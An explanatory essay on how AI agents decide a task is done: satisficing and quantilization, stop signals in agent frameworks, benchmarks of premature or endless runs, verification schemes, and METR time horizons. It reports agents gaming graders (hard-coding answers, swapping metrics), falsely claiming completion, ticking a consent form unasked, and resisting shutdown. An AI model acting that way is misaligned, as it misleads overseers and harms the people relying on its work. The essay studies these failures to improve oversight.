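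Other readers thought that Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. His agent would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. One suggested fix is to cap the value of each outcome at nine paperclips before taking the expectation. The capped agent rejects the gamble, but like the broom, it now maximises a bounded score and can always gain a little by raising the probability that it gets nine paperclips.

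### Choosing among the things people do

A different approach is to limit how far the agent departs from ordinary human behaviour. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that human engineers would use for a migration. It ranks these plans by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of q = 0.1, where the agent picks from the best-scoring 10% of demonstrations. At q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan that people might use.

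This limits effort indirectly. Engineers check a migration a few times and then stop, so a plan with three million checks is very rare or absent in the base distribution, however well it would score.

The method also comes with a guarantee. Discarding 90% of the plans makes each remaining one at most ten times as likely as before. In general, a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. So if c(a) ≥ 0 is the hidden cost of an action a, meaning harm that the score leaves out, then

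expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

Suppose the engineers' plans cause an average of 5 units of hidden harm. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's average is at most 50, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 500. If one human plan in ten thousand destroys the backups, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking such a plan in each migration. An optimiser has no such limit, because the plan with the highest score may be the one that destroys the backups.

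Imitating the engineers limits the average hidden cost to 5, so a 0.1-quantilizer has the better guaranteed result only if its plans score more than 45 points above the engineers' average. This comparison also depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Carey's *When to use quantilization* explains that if actions can be much better than the score indicates but only slightly worse, either plain optimisation or plain imitation offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitation offers any guarantee.

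Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car has to get out of a valley, but its score measures how far to the right it is. An optimiser learned to park on the right-hand hill, although its true score depended on finishing quickly. The quantilizers achieved better true scores than the optimisers in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation at making a one-legged robot hop. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in a pinball game, even though pinball was the only game in which the theory guaranteed anything. The abstract's claim that quantilization beats the baselines on these tasks is therefore stronger than the results support.

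*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. An engineer could perhaps estimate how often past migrations went wrong, but the records will not include harm that nobody noticed.

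The guarantee is also harder to keep for long-running agents, because the factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent with q = 0.1 quantilizes each step separately, a particular sequence of three steps can be up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution, and after two hundred steps the guarantee is too weak to be useful. To keep it, the agent has to choose a whole plan at once, which is hard at the start of a migration in which every repair may reveal a new problem.

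### Penalties for impact, and shorter horizons

A designer could instead penalise the agent for everything it changes, so that it maximises success minus λ times impact, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that it may be much easier to teach a system to avoid unnecessary effects, and to report large ones for checking, than to teach it which effects are harmful. In the database example, a website going offline would count as a large change even if nobody had thought to mention websites.

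Impact is hard to define. A new database is itself a change, so the penalty has to exempt the intended result. The firm would also like to keep the faster website that results from it, but an agent under a crude penalty might slow the site down again to undo the change. Yudkowsky also warns that a naive version of the penalty would lead a powerful system to reshape everything in order to minimise impact. The penalty then has the same problem as the broom's task, because an agent that is 99.9% sure it has disturbed nothing can still gain by acting to become more certain.

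Time limits deal with some of this more simply. If the goal is to have a correct copy on the new server at midnight on Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can affect whether it succeeded, so further checks have no value. A request to finish "as soon as possible" sets no such cutoff, so the agent can keep checking that it finished. A myopic objective goes further than a time limit and counts only the results of the next step or the current episode.

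But a deadline doesn't limit how hard the agent works before it. On Friday evening, an agent whose objective doesn't penalize resource use could rent a thousand machines to compare the copies once more. Drexler notes that a system with a bounded objective doesn't actively pursue distant and long-term effects, because they contribute no value. It also has no reason to avoid them unless the objective penalizes them. If deleting the backups at eleven o'clock freed enough space to finish by midnight, the agent would gain by doing so. Myopia makes this worse, since even the consequences an hour later would not count.

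Training also may not produce the time limit the designer intended. An agent trained on hour-long problems could learn to do well within the hour, but it could equally learn to solve the problem it is given, with no time limit. Agents with these two goals would behave the same way in training but might behave differently on a task that lasts for weeks.

### Language models are not brooms

All these arguments concern agents that compare the expected scores of their options and choose the highest. A language-model agent doesn't normally calculate this way, and it can declare a task finished without estimating the value of another check. The cauldron argument applies to it only if training has produced behaviour that resembles maximisation.

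In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a LessWrong discussion from February 2026, the author called current models satisficers and rejected the cauldron mechanism because these models don't seem to reason about minimising uncertainty. A commenter objected that a model trained to be helpful has no natural stopping point, and the author answered that such models already stop without trouble. A later reply argued that they stop because they handle long contexts badly, and that a more capable model with the same values would behave like a maximiser.

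Neither side offered measurements, but the two positions lead to different predictions. One could give successive models the same easily finished task and a very large budget, then count the actions each takes after reaching a correct result. The reply is right if the models check more as their handling of long contexts improves, and the author is right if they stop at about the same point.

The complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected in 2026 included agents that used up time and money without making progress. An agent that repeats a failing command is making excess effort, but it may simply be stuck, whereas the broom's problem was that each bucket really did help a little. In Palisade's study of shutdown resistance, mentioned in the February discussion, models expressed a wish to avoid shutdown so that they could complete their task. This is closer to the original worry because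 it concerns how far an agent goes for a finite goal, but it doesn't show that the models would have continued once the task was complete.

Good behaviour so far may also be weak evidence about stronger systems. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it, and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimisation power increases. A score that works well for a weak agent may therefore fail for a strong one. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show where current agents are on that scale.

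Training can also produce unlimited effort more directly, by rewarding it. Carey describes a reinforcement learning system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, because this earned more points than completing the race. The race had a finish, but the reward didn't depend on reaching it. The LessWrong discussion presents open-ended rewards like this, along with training on open-ended tasks, as a realistic way for open-ended goals to arise.

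Rewards for finite tasks can push in the same direction. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that dogged pursuit of an objective is important for accomplishing hard things, and that a mind without some tenacity probably couldn't match humanity's achievements in science and engineering. If so, developers who train agents on harder and longer tasks will tend to select for persistence, whether or not they intend to. A reward of 1 for passing the final test and 0 for failing it has the same form as the broom's score. Training on it reinforces any extra check that raises the pass rate, however many resources the check uses.

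Computation costs money, which works against that pressure. Developers can penalise wasted tokens in training, and Drexler expects competition to favour systems that deliver results with bounded time and resources. A price per token, like the cost of 10 in the database example, gives the agent a reason to stop after a few checks. But it doesn't include the 60 in lost orders, which the customer loses and the developer doesn't.

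## Who decides that the work is done, and on what evidence

The harness runs the loop and has to end it, so it needs a signal for when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used software frameworks for building agents decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision normally depends on something the model produces. Three decide in their own code. The last, CrewAI, documents a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so the count is weak evidence about agents in general, but the 13 include the development kits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

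### How a run ends

The most common signal that the work is done is a reply without a tool call. The harness has nothing to execute, so it treats the text as the final answer. Other frameworks give the model a dedicated "finish" tool or check its output for a fixed phrase that marks completion.

A reply without a tool call can end an agent's run whether or not the work is done. An agent that has moved 1.6 million records and then asks whether to convert some oddly formatted dates ends its run the same way as one that has moved them all. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, records both runs as finished, a status its code defines as having completed the current task. It has a separate status for being stuck, but a text-only reply doesn't trigger it. When Wang and colleagues tested a harness with this kind of stop rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model replied with text when it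 should have called a tool.

Many frameworks add a hard limit on turns, time or spending. The default is 5 iterations in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 20 steps in Vercel's kit and 500 iterations in OpenHands. Wang and colleagues classify such a limit as a backstop, not as evidence of completion, because the counter rises at the same rate whether the agent is copying records or repeating a failed login. A migration that stops at turn 500 may have finished at turn 80 or barely begun.

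The backstop is still necessary because the model may never signal that it is done. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly actions without an effective stopping bound. In one of its code examples, the harness adds each web search result to the message history and calls the model again. The loop ends only if the model stops requesting searches.

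The remaining option is an outside check, in which ordinary software runs a test suite or counts the records on the new server and ends the loop if the result is right. This is the only signal of these that depends on the state of the work. But someone has to write a new check for each task, which is probably why so many frameworks rely on the model instead.

### Whether models know how far they have got

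Wang and colleagues tested that reliance with τ²-bench, in which a model handles customer-service cases for a simulated customer. They added one instruction, that every message to the customer end with a tag giving the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. They found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. That state is the same in the first two stages, so they accepted either tag until the model had changed something.

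Eleven models ran the full set of telecom cases, and four of them mostly ignored the instruction. The results for four successive OpenAI models, oldest first, show how the errors have moved:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
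| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The models in these rows differ in reasoning settings as well as age. The last two also wrapped some or all of their replies in extra formatting, which the researchers removed before scoring. Without that step, GPT-6 Astra would have scored zero at every stage, and a harness that read the tags strictly would have gotten no usable information from its replies.

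Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags placed the task before any action had been taken, when it was already under way. The other 10–18% marked the task complete too soon. The newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) were right 74–100% of the time mid-task but only 48–64% of the time after completion, when all their wrong tags named an earlier stage.

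This reluctance may not be an error. The benchmark counts a case as complete once the phone's settings are right, but a careful employee might wait for the customer to confirm that the phone works. GPT-6 Astra reported completion at none of the 42 checkpoints where the customer had not yet confirmed a fix, excluding cases that end with a transfer to a human. The researchers identified confirmations by keywords and don't claim to have found the cause of the reluctance. But if the model was waiting for confirmation, it was applying a stricter completion criterion than the benchmark's.

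A second test, StageIF, uses scripted conversations so every model gets the same history at the same stage. Six of the seven models in the main group reported much more reliably at the end than earlier. One small Qwen model was right 97.9% of the time when the task was finished and 2.9% of the time when one step was done and another remained. The models mostly failed by leaving out the report or calling the next tool instead. Telling them the true stage generally did not eliminate the difference, so lacking that information can't be the whole explanation.

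When Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool that the model needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was just as incomplete as before. Perhaps the models were reporting only that their own part was done. An agent that leaves the last 400,000 records to an engineer could report completion in that sense, and a harness would treat the whole database as moved.

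Wang and colleagues conclude that a harness should not control a task based on these reports alone. Requiring reports can also reduce the number of tasks completed. In a further experiment, the setup that relied on a stage marker completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks than one that stopped when the model made no tool call. In the stage-marker setup, 22.7% of runs ended because the marker was missing, while only 1.6% ended with a premature claim of completion.

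### Stopping too early

A premature stop means ending the work, or declaring it done, before it meets the completion criterion. Failure to stop means continuing to act after the task is complete or when no further progress is possible. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides failure to stop into acting beyond completion and repeating earlier steps without a reason, which is useful because an agent can do either without the other.

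In late 2025 the rates of premature stopping were very high for some models. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked models to build 104 complete Python libraries, each from a written specification and an empty folder. Qwen3-Thinking called the finish tool within 100 turns in 49.0% of tasks. GPT-5 did not call it at all in 84.5% of tasks, typically because it stopped to ask whether it should continue, which would have been appropriate with a user present, but nobody was there to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 never called it within 100 turns and failed to call it at all in only 1.9% of tasks. The 100-turn threshold is a crude measure of stopping too early, since a small library might need fewer turns. But no model passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries in a single run, so few of the early finishes can have been justified.

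These models are now old, but newer ones still stop early. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models act as patient advocates in simulations of 47 real cases. One case was getting a walker for a patient, which meant finding out which insurer pays, obtaining a prescription and placing the order. Of the 1,053 runs that did not reach every required outcome, 71% ended because the agent called the finish tool, and only 21% used up their 150 actions. The closing summaries were not much help to an overseer, because 233 (32%) of the 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete were false. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of such claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. Two people labelling the summaries agreed only moderately on which ones claimed completion, so these percentages are approximate.

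In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the agent can keep improving its score. On AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, agents ended 65.6% of the runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour cap, 77.4% of runs ended early. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had raised their score. The researchers estimated the improvement missed by stopping from other runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point and kept working. Those runs gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

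In 86.7% of the AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete. But these tasks reward every improvement up to the maximum score, and no lower score counts as finished, so for most of them it is unclear what the claim could mean. Strictly speaking, an agent can't stop prematurely if only a perfect score would have been complete. The figures do show that these agents behave quite unlike the broom with the cauldron, which would have used every remaining hour because one more attempt might help.

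In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 79% of unresolved runs hit the time limit, and the agent stopped before its work passed a hidden test in only 19%. These shares presumably depend on how long the time limit is, because an agent that runs out of time has no opportunity to stop too soon.

### Carrying on too long

Failure to stop is harder to measure. If a run ends as soon as the agent calls the finish tool, the log contains no record of what the agent would have done next. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recognised that a dialog box in the network tool Wireshark had stopped responding, then tried to use it for more than 400 further steps. The agent's growing history contained the information it needed to stop trying, but that information did not change what it did.

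An agent that takes over a task from another can also repeat finished work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes an order whose delivery address the first agent had already changed, so that only the final report remained. Claude, taking over with a structured summary, checked the order and sent the report. DeepSeek and Qwen each changed the address again, although they had a record that the update was complete. The researchers looked for this kind of repetition in 19 tasks and found it only in this one. Changing an address twice is harmless, but importing a month of orders twice would duplicate every order.

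The obvious remedy when an agent stops too early is to put it back to work. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that starting a new run whenever an agent quit, within the same overall budget, raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break rules under pressure to finish. Its harness tells the agent "don't stop until it's fully done" and sends it back to work up to six times if it stops before the task is complete. Each reminder states that it does not come from the user, so that the agent has no reason to treat it as permission to break rules.

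A harness has to refuse only unjustified stops, because refusing every stop would replace premature stops with failures to stop. The agent's own account is a poor basis for deciding which stops are justified. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that signal completion explicitly. Asking a second model to read the conversation didn't solve the problem, because these judges treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

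### Making the agent show its evidence

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes that an agent should be able to end its task only by submitting evidence that a simple program can check. The method, Evidence-Carrying Termination, requires three documents. The contract, which the agent cannot write or alter during the run, lists the items an answer must contain, the data each item may draw on and the calculations allowed. The ledger records every tool call and its result. The certificate, which the agent submits, gives for each item a value, the ledger entries that support it and the calculation that connects them.

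Suppose the firm asks how many October orders are missing from its new server. The agent's certificate gives the answer 37, which it obtained by subtracting the count in entry 42 from the count in entry 41. The checking program then does the following:

1. It compares digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the task description and the ledger, with those in the certificate. A mismatch means that the certificate belongs to another task or that the record has changed.
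2. It confirms that the certificate covers every required item and contains no forbidden extras.
3. It looks up entries 41 and 42 and confirms that they exist, that both calls succeeded and that their results are valid.
4. It confirms that the entries concern the right servers and the right month.
5. It confirms that the contract allows subtraction here, and repeats it to see whether the answer is 37.

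If any step fails, the program returns "continue" with a code for the reason. Otherwise it returns "complete". The check doesn't use a language model, so how confident the agent sounds doesn't affect the result.

Liu compared the method with three others: a completion check from an existing agent codebase; the same check inside its surrounding controller, which can attempt one recovery; and a language model that read the whole record. In the main analysis, Liu tested each method on 22 tasks, three times from a point where the work was incomplete and three times from a point where the agent already had all the evidence it needed.

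| Method | Unsupported stops (of 66 incomplete starts) | Supported completions (of all 132) | Refusals of a sound answer (of 66 complete starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing check | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Existing check with controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The zero in the first column is unsurprising, because a program that rejects every unsupported answer will accept none, and a program that always returned "continue" would also score zero. The more informative result is that the agents still completed at least as many tasks. The language model, by contrast, avoided many bad stops but also refused about a third of the sound answers. On average, a run with Evidence-Carrying Termination took 0.9 more turns, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than a run with the controller, and cost a quarter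 of a US cent more.

In an earlier part of the study, which used frozen snapshots of tasks, the program had 0 unsafe completions out of 288, compared with 252 for the existing check. Liu points out that the planted faults matched the things the program checks, which favours it. All the tasks were synthetic and belonged to six types, such as looking up a value, adding up figures or ranking items, and only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed them. The method has therefore not been tested on anything like a two-day migration.

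The program also certifies less than the word "complete" suggests. None of the five steps requires the number of missing orders to be zero, so a well-supported report that 37 are missing passes. That is the right result when the task is to answer a question, but for a migration somebody would have to add a rule that the number must be zero. The program also cannot detect an item that the contract leaves out, or a false entry in the ledger. If an agent never produces a valid certificate, the program will return "continue" every time. Deciding that the agent is stuck takes a separate rule, and Liu's experiment had a hard limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

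### Sending another agent to look

Ma and colleagues instead divide the decision among three agents. A manager keeps a list of the task's requirements and chooses the next piece of work, but has no access to the computer. An executor does that piece and reports back. An auditor inspects the result with read-only tools, and the manager may mark a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The manager can declare the task done, declare it blocked, ask the user for information or permission, or order another round, up to a limit of 25. The executor starts each round without its earlier history, which is how the system got past the frozen Wireshark dialog. The list recorded the failure and the missing evidence, and the next executor collected that evidence another way.

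With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this arrangement raised the share of tasks passed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which mixes graphical and command-line work, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the share rose from 2.8% to 8.3%. The arrangement used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Planning, memory and auditing all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the auditor. With Claude Opus 4.7, the average score on 17 game-related tasks rose from 0.680 to 0.809, but the scores on five of them fell.

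The auditor and Liu's program have nearly opposite weaknesses. The program applies its rules exactly, but only to a record of past tool calls. If the new server lost a table after the agent counted its records, the certificate would still be valid. The auditor inspects the server as it is now and can notice problems that nobody listed. But it is a language model, in these experiments usually the same one that did the work, so it may share the executor's misunderstandings. It also reads the executor's report, although it must base its conclusions on its own findings. For a migration, a firm could reasonably use a fixed rule to check the record counts and an auditor to inspect whatever is hard to check by counting.

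### When the criterion is met and the purpose is not

Suppose the migration has passed all of these checks. The counts match, every customer's name is intact, and the agent has finished in 40 hours for $420. On Monday the firm discovers that the agent copied the records but not their permissions. The accounts department can't open its invoices or, worse, every employee can read every customer's payment details.

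The agent called the finish tool within its limits and the outside check passed, so none of the stop signals showed a problem. Liu's program would have correctly returned "complete", because the contract didn't cover permissions. An auditor might have caught the lost permissions by asking what "move the database" normally includes, but an auditor working only from criteria about records would have passed the migration too.

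An agent that knows of a problem its completion test missed should report it, even if passing the test allows it to stop. The firm asked for a working database and offered the counts as a way of telling whether it had one, so passing that test is a poor defence for an agent that knew the permissions had been lost. If the agent did not know, it is fair to argue that the task was complete and that restoring the permissions is a new task, because the firm wrote the criterion and an agent that second-guesses every criterion would never finish.

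A better criterion would test what people do with the database. A script could log in as a clerk, a manager and someone with no access, try the same ten actions on both servers and compare the results. This would catch the lost permissions even if nobody had thought to check permissions separately. It would not catch everything, so the firm should also keep the old server for a few weeks after the agent has finished.

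In one of Vasudevan and colleagues' simulations, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. The form authorising contact with his doctor's office had a box confirming that he had reviewed when the authorisation ended and how to revoke it. In the run they describe, the agent ticked the box without asking him. Sixteen runs of this case achieved every required outcome, and all sixteen included a false authorisation on that form. The form was complete each time, but it was meant to ensure that the patient had understood and agreed.

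A criterion can also be stricter than the task's purpose. Ma and colleagues describe a task to standardise a document's headings that required agents to apply the styles through the word processor LibreOffice. One agent edited the underlying file directly, and its headings looked right, but it scored 0.00 because it had not followed the required procedure. Somebody who only wanted tidy headings might have been happy with the result.

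### Passing the test instead of doing the task

An agent may also try to pass the test rather than do the task. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research problems, drawn mostly from published papers, and examined all 800 runs, including the code and data the agents left behind. In one task, an agent had to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. The instructions mentioned that one of the equations had the exact solution sin(πx). For that equation, the agent submitted a program that returned sin(πx) without reading the training data, so its error was close to zero even though it had learned nothing from the examples.

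In another run, on error correction for quantum computers, the agent was supposed to search for the best of many possible configurations. Its program could do this search, but only if somebody changed a setting, which the grader never did. By default the program returned a stored answer. The agent explained this in a code comment, so a person reading the code would have known at once, but the test only ran the program and did not check the code.

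Neither Liu's program nor a count of records would reject these submissions, because the values were correct. The problem was how the agents got them, and a check has to look for that specifically. Ma and colleagues' auditor examines where a result came from, so it would have at least some chance of detecting that the agents hadn't used the training data.

Fei and colleagues found less blatant versions in most runs. In 68.1% of runs, agents replaced the required measure with one they could satisfy, and in 69.0% they validated their results circularly or took a similar shortcut. An AI judge assigned these labels and agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. It also found an average of about 16 faults per run, which suggests the categories are broad and many of the faults were minor.

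The most frequent fault, seen in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work, wrote it down and still reported its original conclusion. The researchers consider this kind of label less reliable than the others, but even a much lower figure would mean that agents often have evidence that they should not stop. Nothing in these systems required the agent to act on its review before declaring the work done. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.

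They do not think that adding a score would stop the shortcuts, because agents with an explicit score to reach tended to aim at the score. Hiding the test prevents this, but an honest agent can't use a hidden test to check whether it has finished, and the agents in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* that stopped too soon were working towards a hidden test. A principal can compromise by letting the agent run some tests and hiding others. The agent uses the visible tests to decide when to submit, and the principal uses the hidden ones to decide whether to accept. This works only if the agent makes few submissions, since each rejection reveals something about what the hidden tests check.

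## How long a task is, and what long-task benchmarks show

The 48 hours the firm allowed for its migration are elapsed time. People also measure a task's length by the number of actions it takes, the money or tokens it uses, or the time a skilled person would need to do it. These measures can differ widely for the same task. Suppose the agent finishes the migration after 40 hours and 900 tool calls, at a cost of $420, and an experienced database administrator would have needed 25 hours of work. The agent's time is longer because it includes a night spent mostly waiting for copying to finish.

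METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go that a person would write in stages. Clock time also doesn't measure whether the work succeeded. In September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure counts running time, not successful experiments or discoveries. An agent that repeated a failing command for eight hours would add a full workday to the total.

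The number of actions in a task depends on the agent's tools. An agent could copy two million records with one script or with two million separate commands. Resources are easier to compare because they have a price, but they don't show how long the work lasted. A thousand agents running for an hour use about as much computing as one agent running for six weeks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

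The time a skilled human takes to do a task doesn't depend on the agent, so it can serve as a common scale for models that work at different speeds and prices. However, it varies with which human does the work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses this last measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, which METR later enlarged to about 230. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

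METR pays professionals in these fields, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. If nobody has timed a task, or nobody has finished it, a researcher estimates its length.

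Each agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

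t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon. METR estimated it at 11 hours 59 minutes and the model's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6. The model was therefore expected to fail one in five tasks that take a person just over an hour, even though its 50% horizon was longer than a working day.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A principal who delegates the same kind of task every week may therefore find that the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

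Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises a model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

### The measurements in late 2026

By the spring of 2026, the suite's tasks were nearly too short to measure the best models. None was longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours.

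On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the findings, drawing partly on the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, understandably, since one measurement would mean paying an expert for a week or more.

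Progress has been faster than people close to the measurements expected. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a work week. The 2025 paper extrapolated its own trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon reached 40 hours at the end of 2026, it would need about two more doublings to reach a working month, which at 3.6 months each would take until about the middle of 2027.

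The doubling time is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. Errors like these affect old and new models alike, so they largely cancel out of the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

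This would not hold if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the newest models, the only ones that can do them, would be underrated. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

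### From a 50% horizon to an 80% one

A firm considering an agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon will probably want to know which tasks it can delegate with better than even odds of success. The simplest way to work this out is a model that Ord (2025) proposed for the early METR data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Under this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Forethought's version of the essay gives the rationale that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt.

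With a half-life of 40 hours, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/40).

The agent's risk of failure is then about 1.7% for each hour of human work. For an 80% chance of success,

2^(−t/40) = 0.8, so t = 40 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 40 × 0.322 ≈ 12.9 hours.

A 40-hour horizon at a 50% success rate becomes about 13 hours at 80%. These are hours of human work, so the agent might finish the work in an afternoon.

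METR measured shorter 80% horizons than the half-life model predicts. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives early figures for the leading models of the time, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's results for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by the half-life model | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, early 2025 | about 1 hour | 19 minutes | about 15 minutes |
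| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

METR changed its suite and corrected its statistics between the first row and the last, which may account for part of the apparent widening of the gap. But the gap itself is hard to attribute to method alone. METR estimates that fitting other reasonable curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models. Doubling the horizon for Opus 4.6 would bring it to 2 hours 20 minutes, still well short of the prediction.

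In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant failure rate. The risk of failure per minute seems higher early in a task than later. As a result, the half-life model is too optimistic about tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and too pessimistic about longer ones.

The GPT-5 results suggest one reason. If an agent can't do some tasks at all, it will tend to go wrong on them early, and the attempts that survive the first hour will mostly be at tasks it can do. The risk would then seem to fall over time even if the agent became no more reliable as it worked. A firm therefore can't conclude that an agent can be left alone just because it has run for a while without trouble.

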